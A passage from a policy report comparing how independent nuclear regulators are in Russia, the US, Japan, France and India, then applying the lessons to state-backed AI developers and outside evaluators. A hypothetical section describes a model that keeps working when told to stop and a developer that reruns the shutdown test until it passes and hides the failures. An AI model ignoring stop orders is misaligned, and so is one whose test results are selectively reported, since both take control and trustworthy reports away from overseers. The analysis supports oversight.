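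Paks II shows that a project is harder to push through when several outside bodies can delay it. Hungary also has other choices, and in 2026 its new government was considering replacing Rosatom as main contractor, according to Bellona. Rosatom seems to see its relationship with the regulator as friendlier. "We work as one team with both the customer and the supervisory body," its newsletter reported. A builder and a regulator need to talk often, but a regulator should be uncomfortable being described as part of the builder's team.

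Fennovoima, the Finnish company that had ordered the Hanhikivi reactor, terminated the contract in May 2022. It cited delays on the Russian side and the greater risk to supplies after the invasion of Ukraine. Rosatom has a strong reason to listen to a customer that can afford to leave, although Nikitin names Finland as a country that found leaving very costly.

China probably has the most leverage of any buyer. It finances its own reactors, builds everything except the section that houses the reactor, and will make the fuel under a Russian licence.

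### Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in early March 2022. Russia claimed to have annexed the surrounding region that September, and in October President Putin ordered his government to take the plant into federal ownership, with a Rosatom company as its operator. In Russia's view, the reactors therefore need Russian licences.

Ukraine considers the annexation void. It says the plant still belongs to its state company Energoatom and that only Ukraine's regulator can license it. The UN General Assembly rejected the annexation in October 2022, and Digges describes the plant as internationally recognised Ukrainian property.

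Rosatom has cited the Russian licences as proof that the Zaporizhzhia plant is safe. When Rostekhnadzor licensed unit 2 for ten years, Rosatom said the licence confirmed that the unit's equipment, safety systems and staff fully met Russian requirements (World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator issues operating licence for second Zaporizhzhia unit*). It also said the regulator's backing opened the way for nuclear power to develop in the region.

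Inspections at Zaporizhzhia are worth having, even from Rostekhnadzor, which has no recognised authority there. Rosatom controls the reactors, and Ukraine's inspectors cannot do their normal work at the plant. But according to Bellona, Rosatom said that IAEA director general Rafael Grossi had been told at talks in Moscow about preparations to restart the reactors "carried out jointly with Rostekhnadzor", including getting the licences. This may only mean that the two bodies held the usual discussions before an application. If Rostekhnadzor helped to prepare the restart itself, it was judging work it had taken part in.

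The plant's safety also depends on things no operator can guarantee in a war, such as working power lines and a reliable supply of cooling water. After those talks, Likhachev told journalists that Rosatom had already made the equipment needed to solve the water problem, which suggests the problem remained.

### Ferapontov's appointment to the IAEA

In November 2026, Grossi chose Ferapontov to lead the IAEA's Department of Nuclear Energy, which helps countries plan and run nuclear power programmes. Ferapontov's Russian predecessor, Mikhail Chudakov, was a former senior Rosatom manager who had held the post since 2015. The IAEA had suspended Chudakov in September after an ethics investigation into a book he published under a pseudonym. According to Digges, this was unrelated to Chudakov's links to Rosatom.

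Grossi proposed Ferapontov to the agency's Board of Governors on 16 November. Five days later, a Russian diplomat in Vienna confirmed that Grossi had approved the appointment and that Ferapontov would arrive in early 2027. Grossi called him a well-known expert in nuclear safety and security, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Ferapontov was an insurance executive before he joined the regulator, where he became deputy head in 2008.

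Ukraine, which had already sanctioned Ferapontov over Zaporizhzhia, argued on 24 November that the choice broke the IAEA's requirements for integrity and independence. A week earlier, Greenpeace had pointed out that he made an official visit to the occupied plant in April 2024. EU spokesman Christian Wigand described Russia's participation in international forums as part of an effort to normalise its standing.

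Grossi treated the appointment as an ordinary staffing decision in an interview with the BBC. He said international civil servants must act independently of their governments. That is a reasonable answer to a general objection to Russians, but Ukraine's complaint is about what Ferapontov has already done. Nikitin was not surprised by the choice. He thinks that since the war began, the IAEA has followed a policy of "practical non-intervention" over Russia's seizure of Ukrainian nuclear sites. The agency also has a reason to stay on good terms with Moscow, because it needs Russian cooperation to monitor Zaporizhzhia.

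### Independence from the state and from Rosatom

The Zaporizhzhia licences show that Rostekhnadzor follows the Russian state's position on who owns the plant. As a government agency, it could not have refused a licence on the ground that the plant was Ukrainian. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires separation from the industry, which in Russia chiefly means Rosatom, but not independence from the state on such questions.

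Zaporizhzhia is a poor test of that separation because the government and Rosatom wanted the same result. If Rostekhnadzor overlooked a safety problem there, an outsider could not tell whether it was trying to please the government or Rosatom. A refusal on technical grounds would have been more revealing. Three of the reactors still had no Russian licence in early December 2026, but Rosatom may not have reached that stage with them. Ferapontov's appointment is even weaker evidence because it does not show how he has handled applications from Rosatom.

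A better test would be a dispute in which the Kremlin had no strong interest, such as one over an expensive repair at an ordinary Russian plant. Exports make such disputes rarer. Russia has put up $25 billion for El Dabaa alone, so its government now has a financial interest in any fault Rostekhnadzor finds in a VVER-1200 at home.

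## Is the problem the combined roles, state ownership or weak outside checks?

Three explanations fit the Russian case. The first is that the organisation promoting nuclear power also had a say in regulating it. The second is that the state owned the industry, so a safety order that stopped a plant cost the government money. The third is that no court, newspaper or parliament could protect the regulator when a minister or president overruled it. All three conditions held in Russia for most of the period since 1991, so the Russian record alone cannot show which mattered most.

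Other countries had some of these conditions without the others. If combined roles are the problem, regulation should be weak wherever one body both promotes nuclear power and oversees its safety, even if the plants are privately owned, and it should improve once the roles are separated. If state ownership is the problem, a separate regulator should still have trouble controlling a state-owned operator. If outside checks matter most, countries with strong courts and parliaments should correct a bad arrangement fairly quickly, whoever owns the reactors.

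### The American split of 1974

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) developed nuclear weapons, promoted civil nuclear power and regulated its safety. These duties were much like Minatom's, but private utilities owned most American power plants. A scholarly history on the website of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator, found that weapons and promotion took up most of the AEC's attention and resources.

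During the 1960s critics charged that the AEC's rules were too lax on radiation, reactor safety, the choice of sites and the environment. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC was not properly applying a new environmental law. By 1974 the criticism was so strong that Congress decided to abolish the agency. According to a short official history from the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should have the two roles. Supporters probably saw that a licence was less useful to a utility if the public distrusted the agency that issued it.

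According to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025), President Gerald Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened the following January. The promotional role went to a research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Both successors survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

The AEC's history counts against the ownership explanation, because its regulation drew heavy criticism even though most of the plants were private. It also shows that a legislature can separate the roles without waiting for a disaster. But separation did not quickly solve the problem. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived inside the NRC.

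### Japan's regulator inside the industry ministry

When the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), still belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. A private company, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. Japan's parliament had set up the commission, which interviewed 1,167 people. It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA, one of the regulators, knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but gave it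 no specific instructions. NISA had also told operators that they did not need to plan for a total loss of power, and then asked them to write the report justifying this. The commission had to use its legal powers to get the evidence because NISA had not responded to several requests.

Private ownership did not make TEPCO safer. The company opposed new rules because they would interrupt plant operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. It was also less independent of the state than its private ownership suggested, since the commission found that it relied on the ministry and expected the government to take final responsibility.

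Japan also fits poorly with the third explanation, weak outside checks. It had an elected parliament, a free press and working courts throughout, yet none of them forced a change before the accident. Such checks help only if people use them, and the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that nuclear power had become "immune to scrutiny by civil society".

In September 2012 Japan opened a new Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the industry ministry, with commissioners who need parliament's consent. Less than two months earlier, the state had taken majority control of TEPCO to keep it solvent. The new regulator still barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant from April 2021 until December 2023 over security failures. Its predecessor inside the ministry, NISA, had deferred to TEPCO when the company was private. This is good evidence that the regulator's separation from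 the ministry mattered more than who owned the operator, although the Fukushima accident had also made the Japanese public much less tolerant of lapses.

### France's state-owned operator

EDF, which runs all of France's nuclear power plants, has been fully state-owned since June 2023, and the government held a large majority of its shares before that. State ownership has not disabled France's regulator, which suggests that it is not enough on its own to disable one.

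A law of June 2006 made France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, independent of ministers. The President chose three of its five commissioners, and the presidents of the two houses of parliament one each. Commissioners served a single six-year term, so they had little to gain by pleasing whoever appointed them. In September 2017 ASN ordered EDF to shut down all four reactors at Tricastin, in southern France, because part of a canal embankment might fail in a strong earthquake and flood the site. EDF reinforced the embankment before restarting them. The government bore most of the cost as EDF's main shareholder but did not reverse the order, whereas the Russian authorities did reverse one at Mayak in 1997.

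France has since reorganised this system. ASN used to get much of its technical advice from a separate public institute, IRSN, which helped to trace the ruthenium cloud to the southern Urals. In 2023 the government proposed merging the two, but the National Assembly rejected this. Parliament passed a new version in 2024, and the merged authority, ASNR, started work on 1 January 2025. The government argued that one body would make better use of scarce experts and decide more quickly as EDF prepared to build new reactors. Many IRSN staff objected that experts should reach their conclusions separately from the officials who act on them.

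The merger did not give EDF or a ministry any part in licensing, so the main separation remains. But it removed a separate source of expert opinion soon after the state became EDF's only owner. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is also what we would expect if state ownership were the problem. The first difficult dispute over a new reactor will be a better test.

### India's regulator and the atomic energy establishment

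India combined all the roles under one official. The chairman of its Atomic Energy Commission also headed the government department that owned the power plants, and the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board answered to the Commission. The board, created in 1983, worked under executive authority and had no law of its own, as Indian Infrastructure's *A New Approach* explains. The government could therefore have changed the board's powers without parliament's approval.

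Indian officials knew about the problem. In 2011, after Fukushima, the government introduced a bill to create a regulator with its own legal basis, and in 2012 the national auditor criticised the board's status. The bill lapsed in 2014.

India reformed its nuclear regulator when the government wanted private investment. The SHANTI Act of December 2025 lets private companies build, own and run nuclear power plants under a government licence, according to News On AIR (2025), the news service of India's public broadcaster. The same law put the regulatory board on a statutory footing. Investors had reason to want this change, because a company risking its own money needs to know which body can stop its reactor and on what grounds.

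The new arrangement still leaves the nuclear establishment with a lot of influence. *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill* (Toppo, 2025) summarises the text that the government introduced. The Atomic Energy Commission sets up the committee that recommends the regulator's members. Members serve for three years and can stay for up to three more, which gives those who hope to stay a reason not to annoy the Commission. The Commission's chairman also leads the council that hears appeals against the regulator's decisions. The council includes the director of the main state nuclear laboratory and the head of the regulator, who would help judge appeals against his or her own agency. A further appeal can go to the electricity tribunal.

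If private companies build reactors, India will have private operators and a regulator with close ties to the promoter, much as Japan had before 2011. But appeals against the Indian regulator's decisions will go to a tribunal that the nuclear establishment does not run.

### The NRC since 2025

The United States kept nuclear promotion and safety regulation separate for about 50 years without a serious reversal. President Donald Trump, who wants far more nuclear power, began to bring the NRC under his control in February 2025, when he ordered independent agencies to submit significant rules for White House review. Commissioners had previously voted on rules in public and published their reasons. Michigan Public reported that they would now vote in closed session and then send the rule to the White House for up to 90 days. The NRC told Camacho (2026, *How the NRC lost its independence*) that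 the President decides if the commission and the White House cannot agree.

Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), followed on 23 May. It set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It directed the NRC to cut staff, rewrite its rules within 18 months and make "facilitating nuclear power" part of its mission. It also required the NRC to decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on an existing reactor's continued operation within a year. Congress had already passed a law in 2024 requiring the NRC to regulate efficiently and not limit nuclear energy unnecessarily.

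Trump argued in his order that the NRC was too cautious. Utilities completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Delay does harm if the alternative is a power station that pollutes the air. However, Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Camacho that the administration was testing a theory that regulation was the obstacle, and safety advocates blame cheap gas and a lack of finance more than regulation.

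In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner at the NRC who had opposed cuts to the federal workforce. By February 2026 the NRC had lost more than a tenth of its staff. A legal adviser from the Department of Energy also sat on the committee steering the NRC's reform. Three current officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House.

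David Wright, then chair of the NRC, told senators that the same adviser had expected the agency to "sort of rubber-stamp" designs approved by the Energy and Defense Departments. Someone else familiar with the meeting said Wright had mischaracterised the remark. In October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule that lets applicants use an earlier authorisation from either department as evidence that a design is safe. Applicants must still show how the design meets the NRC's requirements and account for any changes to the design or site. The rule therefore requires more than a rubber stamp, but some of the safety evidence will now come from the department responsible for promotion.

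The largest change came on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a president can dismiss the heads of multimember agencies without giving a cause. The dissent named the NRC among the agencies affected (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who use the President's power must answer to him so that he can answer to voters. This is a serious argument about accountability, but the ruling lets a president who wants to quadruple nuclear power dismiss the people who might refuse a licence.

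The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) predicts that accidents will become more likely unless the NRC, the industry, insurers and Congress do more to prevent them. It expects only limited help from the courts, because judges usually review a licence after the NRC has granted it and are not experts on reactors. Insurers could raise premiums for companies that analyse their risks poorly.

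The NRC's present chairman, Ho Nieh, denies that faster licensing has compromised safety. "Independence does not mean isolation," he said at an event covered in Acharya's *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (2026). In November the NRC announced a narrower role for its independent committee of reactor experts, which will concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change.

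None of these accounts describes a reactor that the NRC licensed against its engineers' advice, so the effect on safety is still a prediction. The White House review has even slowed some work, including a rule for fusion machines that commissioners were ready to publish in May 2025. Members of Congress can still question the commissioners in public, as Democrats did at a House hearing covered by E&E News' *‘Not under attack’*. But within about a year and a half of Trump's first order, the commissioners had lost the protection from dismissal that Congress had relied on in 1974.

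### Russia beside the other four

The table compares the arrangements before each country's main reform, or the current one where no single reform stands out.

| Country | Who owned the plants | Where the regulator sat | Who outside could force a change | What prompted or prevented reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to 1974 | Mostly private utilities | Inside the AEC, which also promoted nuclear power | Congress and the courts | Loss of trust among both critics and supporters |
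| Japan, to 2012 | Private companies | Inside the industry ministry | Parliament and the courts, which did little before 2011 | The Fukushima accident |
| France | EDF, under state control | Separate authority since 2006 | Parliament, which first rejected the merger | Plans for new reactors and a shortage of experts |
| India, to 2025 | The state | Under the Atomic Energy Commission | Parliament, the courts and the national auditor | A 2011 bill lapsed; the wish for private investment revived reform |
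| Russia | The state | Separate until 2004, then in a general inspectorate; Rosatom holds some safety powers | Mainly the President and government; foreign donors and the IAEA had some influence | Presidents and governments weakened the regulator, then partly restored it after 2010 |

On its own, state ownership is the weakest of the three explanations. The AEC and NISA regulated private plants poorly, and ASN stopped a company that the state mostly owned. Ownership probably still matters, because it gives a government a financial reason to resent a strict regulator.

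Combined roles explain more, since they were present in the three countries where critics or official inquiries found regulation weakest, and Japan's regulator became noticeably firmer once it left the industry ministry. But they do not fully explain Russia. Gosatomnadzor's status as a separate body left it free to object over submarine fuel in 2000, but the government was still able to overrule it.

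Outside checks help to explain what happened next. Congress could abolish the AEC, and Japan's parliament could make NISA hand over documents. Russia's parliament carried out no comparable investigation of the ruthenium release. The best-documented outside pressure on behalf of Russia's regulator came from European aid programmes and IAEA reviews. Even so, Japan's checks failed for decades, and the US Supreme Court removed a protection it had upheld since 1935.

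Most plausibly, combined roles make regulation weak, and outside checks affect how long it stays weak. A comparison of five countries cannot prove this, because three yes-or-no conditions give eight possible combinations and the five countries cover only some of them. For instance, none combines private plants with a separate regulator and weak courts, a case that would help show how much state ownership contributed to weak regulation in Russia.

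The countries are also well known partly because something went wrong there or because their nuclear industries are large. A small country whose energy ministry has regulated its reactors well would probably not be among them. Often, several possible causes changed at the same time. In 2012 Japan created a new regulator and took control of TEPCO while nearly all its reactors were shut and the public was angry, so no one can credit the later improvement to the new regulator alone.

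### Can a regulator be too far from the industry?

Some people argue that a regulator learns more by staying close to the companies it regulates. The engineers who design and run a reactor know its faults best, and they may mention a problem to a colleague before they would report it to an inspector. On this view, strict separation leaves the regulator reading documents it only partly understands.

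There is some evidence that knowledge of the industry helps a nuclear regulator. Vishnevsky's years in the industry prepared him better for running one than General Pulikovsky's military career did. According to the National Diet of Japan, that country's regulators served the industry's interests partly because of their "lack of expertise". In the United States, guidance from January 2026 lets NRC staff observe a developer's work with the Department of Energy before it applies for a commercial licence. Steve Burns, a former NRC chairman who criticised the White House review of rules, called this guidance a "good thing" when speaking to Camacho.

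Strict rules from a distant regulator can also make operators complacent. In its ten-year review, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) warned about "homework style" regulation, in which companies work through the regulator's requirements and then believe they have achieved safety, even though the rules cover only the events that someone foresaw. Regular technical discussion can help a company look for dangers that the rules have missed.

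But NISA was close to the industry and still lacked expertise. Worse, it did not act on what it knew, including the danger from a tsunami. Better information would not have helped much while the regulator was unwilling to make TEPCO spend money. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, said in PBS's *Report Blames Japanese Government for Nuclear Meltdown* that regulators around the world often have cosy relationships with the nuclear industry, and that the same happens in many other industries.

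A regulator can get most of the benefits of working closely with the industry without being controlled by it. It can hire engineers from operating companies, keep inspectors at the plants and watch tests, as long as the organization that promotes nuclear power does not choose the regulator's head or set its budget. This is easier in a country with several nuclear employers. An American inspector who angers one utility can still hope to work for another, whereas most of the comparable jobs in Russia's civil nuclear industry are with Rosatom.

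## What does the Russian case suggest for state AI champions?

A state AI champion is a company or agency that a government owns, controls or favours as its main developer or supplier of advanced AI. As with Rosatom, someone has to check the safety of its products, and may have to refuse something the government wants. Russia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States have arranged these checks in different ways. The five tests of a nuclear regulator's independence help to compare them.

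In November 2025 Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chief executive of Sberbank, Russia's leading AI developer, likened the countries able to build their own large language models to a "nuclear club", according to Modern Diplomacy's *Russia Says AI Will Create a New ‘Nuclear Club’ of Global Powers* (2025). He was talking about influence between states, not safety. The comparison of AI developers with Rosatom is this report's inference from the nuclear record, as are the lessons that follow, except those that a named writer on AI has reached independently.

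### Sberbank and Russia's AI law

Sberbank is Russia's largest bank, and the Finance Ministry owns half of it, according to Gateway House's *The Kremlin*. It develops the GigaChat family of language models. It planned to invest 350 billion roubles (roughly $4.7 billion) in AI in 2026, as Haberler's *Sber, 2027-2029 stratejisinde yapay zekaya öncelik vererek öncü rol hedefliyor* (2026) reported.

In May 2019 President Putin ordered Sberbank to gather ideas for a national AI strategy, and by that summer he had a draft to review. The draft called for national standards for testing and certifying AI systems, and for rules on who is responsible when one causes damage, according to Bendett's *Sneak Preview* (2019). Sberbank would have to follow both the standards and the rules. Its chief executive, German Gref, also co-chaired a government subcommittee on AI with the economy minister (CSET's *Development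 of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the notice that announced the subcommittee). In February 2026 Putin put Gref on a new presidential commission whose tasks include analysing the "key risks and threats" of AI. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) reports that the defence minister and the head of the FSB security service are also members, so Gref is far from the most powerful person on the commission.

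Sberbank also has a role in AI ethics. In May 2022 Andrey Neznamov, who ran its centre for AI regulation, became chairman of the commission that oversees Russia's AI ethics code, according to AI Alliance's *A Commission on AI Ethics has been established in Russia*. The commission was to develop methods for assessing the risks of AI systems and whether signatories kept to the code. Sberbank was one of the first signatories. AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* describes the code as voluntary and nonbinding, and many industries write such codes for themselves, so Sberbank's role matters less than Rosatom's rules on nuclear material, which bind even the regulator.

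Neznamov and two Sberbank colleagues later published a favourable account of Russian AI regulation, *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025). It cites surveys in which the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35 to 22 per cent between 2021 and 2023. This could mean that the rules were sensible or that they required little of developers.

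Russia's first AI law, No. 243-FZ of July 2026, began as a bill on the "fundamentals of state regulation" of AI. After complaints from business, the government cut it from 21 articles to 13 and renamed it a law on supporting AI development. It also dropped a category of "trusted" models for government and critical infrastructure, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026). Gateway House describes that category as part of the final law, but summaries by two law firms list only "sovereign" and "national" models. A Russian company must be able to reproduce a sovereign model by itself, while a national model may include foreign open-source parts.

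According to one of those summaries, Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), the developers must take measures to keep a model safe, write the rules for its operation and retirement, and keep enough documentation for someone to assess its safety. The state may also let them help draft ethics rules and propose changes in AI policy. The duties begin in March 2027, and the authorities have not yet set penalties, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

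It is normal for a developer to write its own operating rules. Nuclear operators do so too, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety gives them primary responsibility for safety, but they must then satisfy a regulator. Under draft rules published in November 2026, an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would test models proposed for sovereign or national status. The digital ministry would check the documents and consult the security agencies, and a government commission would decide, according to Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026).

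Testing by an outside laboratory is better than self-testing, but the institute would check whether a model complies with Russian law and fits the "cultural context". The law also requires conformity with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* predicts that developers will respond by making their models refuse more political questions. A model could pass such a test and still be dangerous in ways unrelated to politics.

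The digital ministry is also a promoter. Its minister, Maksut Shadayev, wants more Russian models on the register. He also wants the state to require them in education, healthcare, government and critical infrastructure, with some exceptions, partly because the developers need customers and income (SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026)). He is in much the same position as the industry minister who was responsible for both Rosatom's predecessor and the nuclear regulator in the spring of 2004. Large companies have objected that free foreign models are sometimes better. The ministry has offered to let users run a free foreign model alongside a sovereign one and compare the results. Rosatom has never faced such a test at home.

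### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In Abu Dhabi, the same people lead AI policy and AI development. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42, the country's best-known AI group. In January 2024, Abu Dhabi created an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council to develop and carry out AI policy, with Tahnoon as chairman and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as a member. An official who wanted to stop a G42 product on safety grounds would have to overrule Tahnoon, who has more authority over AI policy than even Gref has in Russia.

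Saudi Arabia has partly separated the two jobs. Its data and AI authority, SDAIA, sets policy and developed an Arabic language model, ALLaM. In May 2025 the kingdom launched a separate company, Humain, to build and sell AI, including ALLaM. But Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both SDAIA and Humain, so they are separate only below the level of chairman.

The strongest outside pressure on these companies has come from abroad, because they need American chips. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and took a seat on its board, under an agreement backed by assurances to the US and UAE governments. European aid once gave Russia a similar reason to keep Gosatomnadzor involved in civil nuclear safety. But the American conditions were mainly meant to keep technology away from China, so they would not necessarily catch an unsafe model.

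### The United States

The leading American AI developers are private companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models before release if the developers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed since 2024, and many other leading developers now do too, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Commerce Department, which oversees this testing, also promotes American business. An executive order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, put it in charge of a programme to sell American AI systems abroad.

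On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed another order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which was narrower than many in Washington had expected. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. According to the law and policy site Just Security, the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, which the President could not have imposed without authority from Congress. Duque (2026) summarises the order in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*.

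Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law, on export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using one of the models, Claude Fable 5. Amazon's report of a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the measure. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that officials had acted without formal testing or an agreed threshold for danger.

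Later that month, under government pressure, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that federal officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and Lawfare reached a similar conclusion.

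Gosatomnadzor had a published procedure and three stated grounds for refusing a licence, but the government could overrule it. The Commerce Department had no such procedure for AI models, yet it took two off the market. This shows that the American government can stop a release, but it is weaker evidence that the government would do so for good safety reasons. Transformer could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked, and the James Madison Institute had warned before these events that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool. With published criteria, a developer would at least know what it had to fix.

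| Test | Russia | Abu Dhabi | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head? | The government appoints the officials who decide a model's status | The ruler appoints the policy council, whose chairman also chairs G42 | The President appoints the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI |
| Who controls money and staff? | The state funds both the testing institute and the ministry, and half owns Sberbank | The emirate's government, whose investment fund Mubadala holds shares in G42 | Congress and the Commerce Department |
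| Who writes the rules? | The ministry, with industry's help; developers write their own operating rules | The policy council | Developers mostly write their own tests; the federal framework is unpublished |
| Does it have access? | Through testing, when a developer wants sovereign or national status | The council's leaders have it through G42; others depend on them | By agreement, for up to 30 days before release |
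| Can it stop work? | The government can reserve certain uses for approved models; it has set no penalties | The council's leaders could, but they also run the developer | The Commerce Department did so in June 2026, through export controls |

None of the three has a body like Gosatomnadzor, whose main job was to check the industry and refuse permission when necessary. Congress could create one for AI outside the Commerce Department. But under the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on independent agencies, a president could probably dismiss its members without giving a reason.

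### A model that fails its safety test

Suppose a government creates a national AI corporation that trains models, sells them abroad, supplies the armed forces and writes its own safety tests. The president has promised a new model by a national holiday six weeks away, and two foreign governments have paid deposits.

One of the tests checks whether the model stops when told to. Halfway through a long office task, testers tell it to stop, and they repeat this 100 times. The corporation allows one failure, but the model keeps working in three of the trials.

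The head of testing reports the test results to the director general, who is also responsible for the launch. Russia's nuclear minister was in the same position in 1997, responsible for both production targets and repairs. A good director general would postpone the launch and have the model retrained, but he could also ask the testers to try again.

If the model really ignores the instruction 3 per cent of the time, the chance of no more than one failure in 100 trials is

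0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.195, or about 19 per cent.

The chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 1 − 0.805⁵, or about 66 per cent. The corporation can therefore probably report a pass within a few days, without improving the model or falsifying anything, by repeating the test and reporting only a passing result. Someone who saw all 500 trials would see about 15 failures on average. The chance of five or fewer, which would keep the model within the limit overall, is well under 1 per cent.

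The director general could also raise the limit six weeks before the launch. A limit does little to constrain a launch if the person responsible for the launch can raise it, even with a decent argument. He might have one, since AI tests are often crude, and in one of the three failures the model may only have finished saving a file before it stopped. Rosatom's engineers likewise know a great deal about the rules they help to write.

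If the law requires an outside laboratory to confirm the result, it matters who hires the laboratory. Under the system Russia had chosen by 2013, the applicant picks the reviewer from an approved list and pays for the work. Under a similar system for AI, a developer might not rehire a laboratory for its next model if the laboratory had asked for the records of all five attempts.

The application then goes to the regulator, which has a handful of engineers who could earn several times as much at the corporation. Russia's nuclear regulator also struggled with a pay gap, and the gap in AI would probably be wider. One of the engineers notices that the records cover a single test and asks for the rest. The corporation replies that the army will use the same model, so the records are secret. In 2000, a Minatom official similarly told Gosatomnadzor that it had no right to study the submarine-fuel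 casks.

If the regulator still refuses to license the state AI champion's model, the government could back the regulator, or it could let the champion license any model with a military use, much as Russia gave Minatom the right to license military-related nuclear work. If the regulator's head objects, the government may remove him on the grounds that he has reached retirement age.

The two foreign buyers know none of this. They see a model licensed in its home country and, if they have no testers of their own, will probably accept it. Sberbank is looking for such customers. According to the Atlantic Council, Vedyakhin told Reuters in June 2026 that the bank was targeting countries, from Africa to Oceania, that want a national AI system but cannot afford to develop one. The same analysis notes that Russia's AI law does not settle whether such a buyer would get a copy of the model to run itself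 or only access to a service in Russia, or who would control updates and audits.

Sooner or later, a ministry in one of the buying countries tells the model to stop a batch of payments, and the model keeps going. The corporation could fix the fault within days for every customer who uses the model online, while no reactor builder could fix bad concrete that quickly. But the corporation would first have to admit the fault. If it also led the inquiry, as Rosatom led one into the ruthenium cloud of 2017, the buyers might never learn about the four unreported tests.

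The cheapest protection would have been to require the corporation to send every test result, passed or failed, to someone outside it. This takes few staff, and it would have exposed the repeated attempts in the first week. The government could still have overruled the regulator, but ministers would have known that the model had failed.

### Resident inspectors and embedded evaluators

Private AI developers also combine promotion and safety roles. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, write most of the tests and decide when to release them. Japan's experience with TEPCO, the private owner of the Fukushima plant, gives no reason to think that private ownership makes combining these roles safe.

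In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI.

The METR staff, whom Anthropic compared to resident bank examiners, also resemble the resident inspectors at Russia's nuclear power plants. Both groups can hear about problems that never reach a formal report, but they can also become too friendly with their hosts.

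The evaluators are better placed than the Russian inspectors were in that they can publish. Gosatomnadzor marked its annual reports for internal use from 1996. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. METR also works with both companies, so it can compare them and would still have work if one ended its agreement. A Russian institute that reviews reactor safety has few customers outside Rosatom.

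But the evaluators cannot stop a release. A Gosatomnadzor inspector could issue orders under federal law, although the government sometimes overturned the regulator's decisions. METR's staff are at Anthropic by agreement, and they can act on a dangerous model only by persuading the company or telling the public. Bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compared the evaluators, have the authority of a government agency.

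Russia has invited foreign experts into its nuclear power plants many times, and they found weaknesses, but it kept them away from weapons work. A state AI champion could admit evaluators on similar terms. If the same offices also supplied the army, the champion would find it harder to decide what evaluators could see.

### Where the comparison breaks

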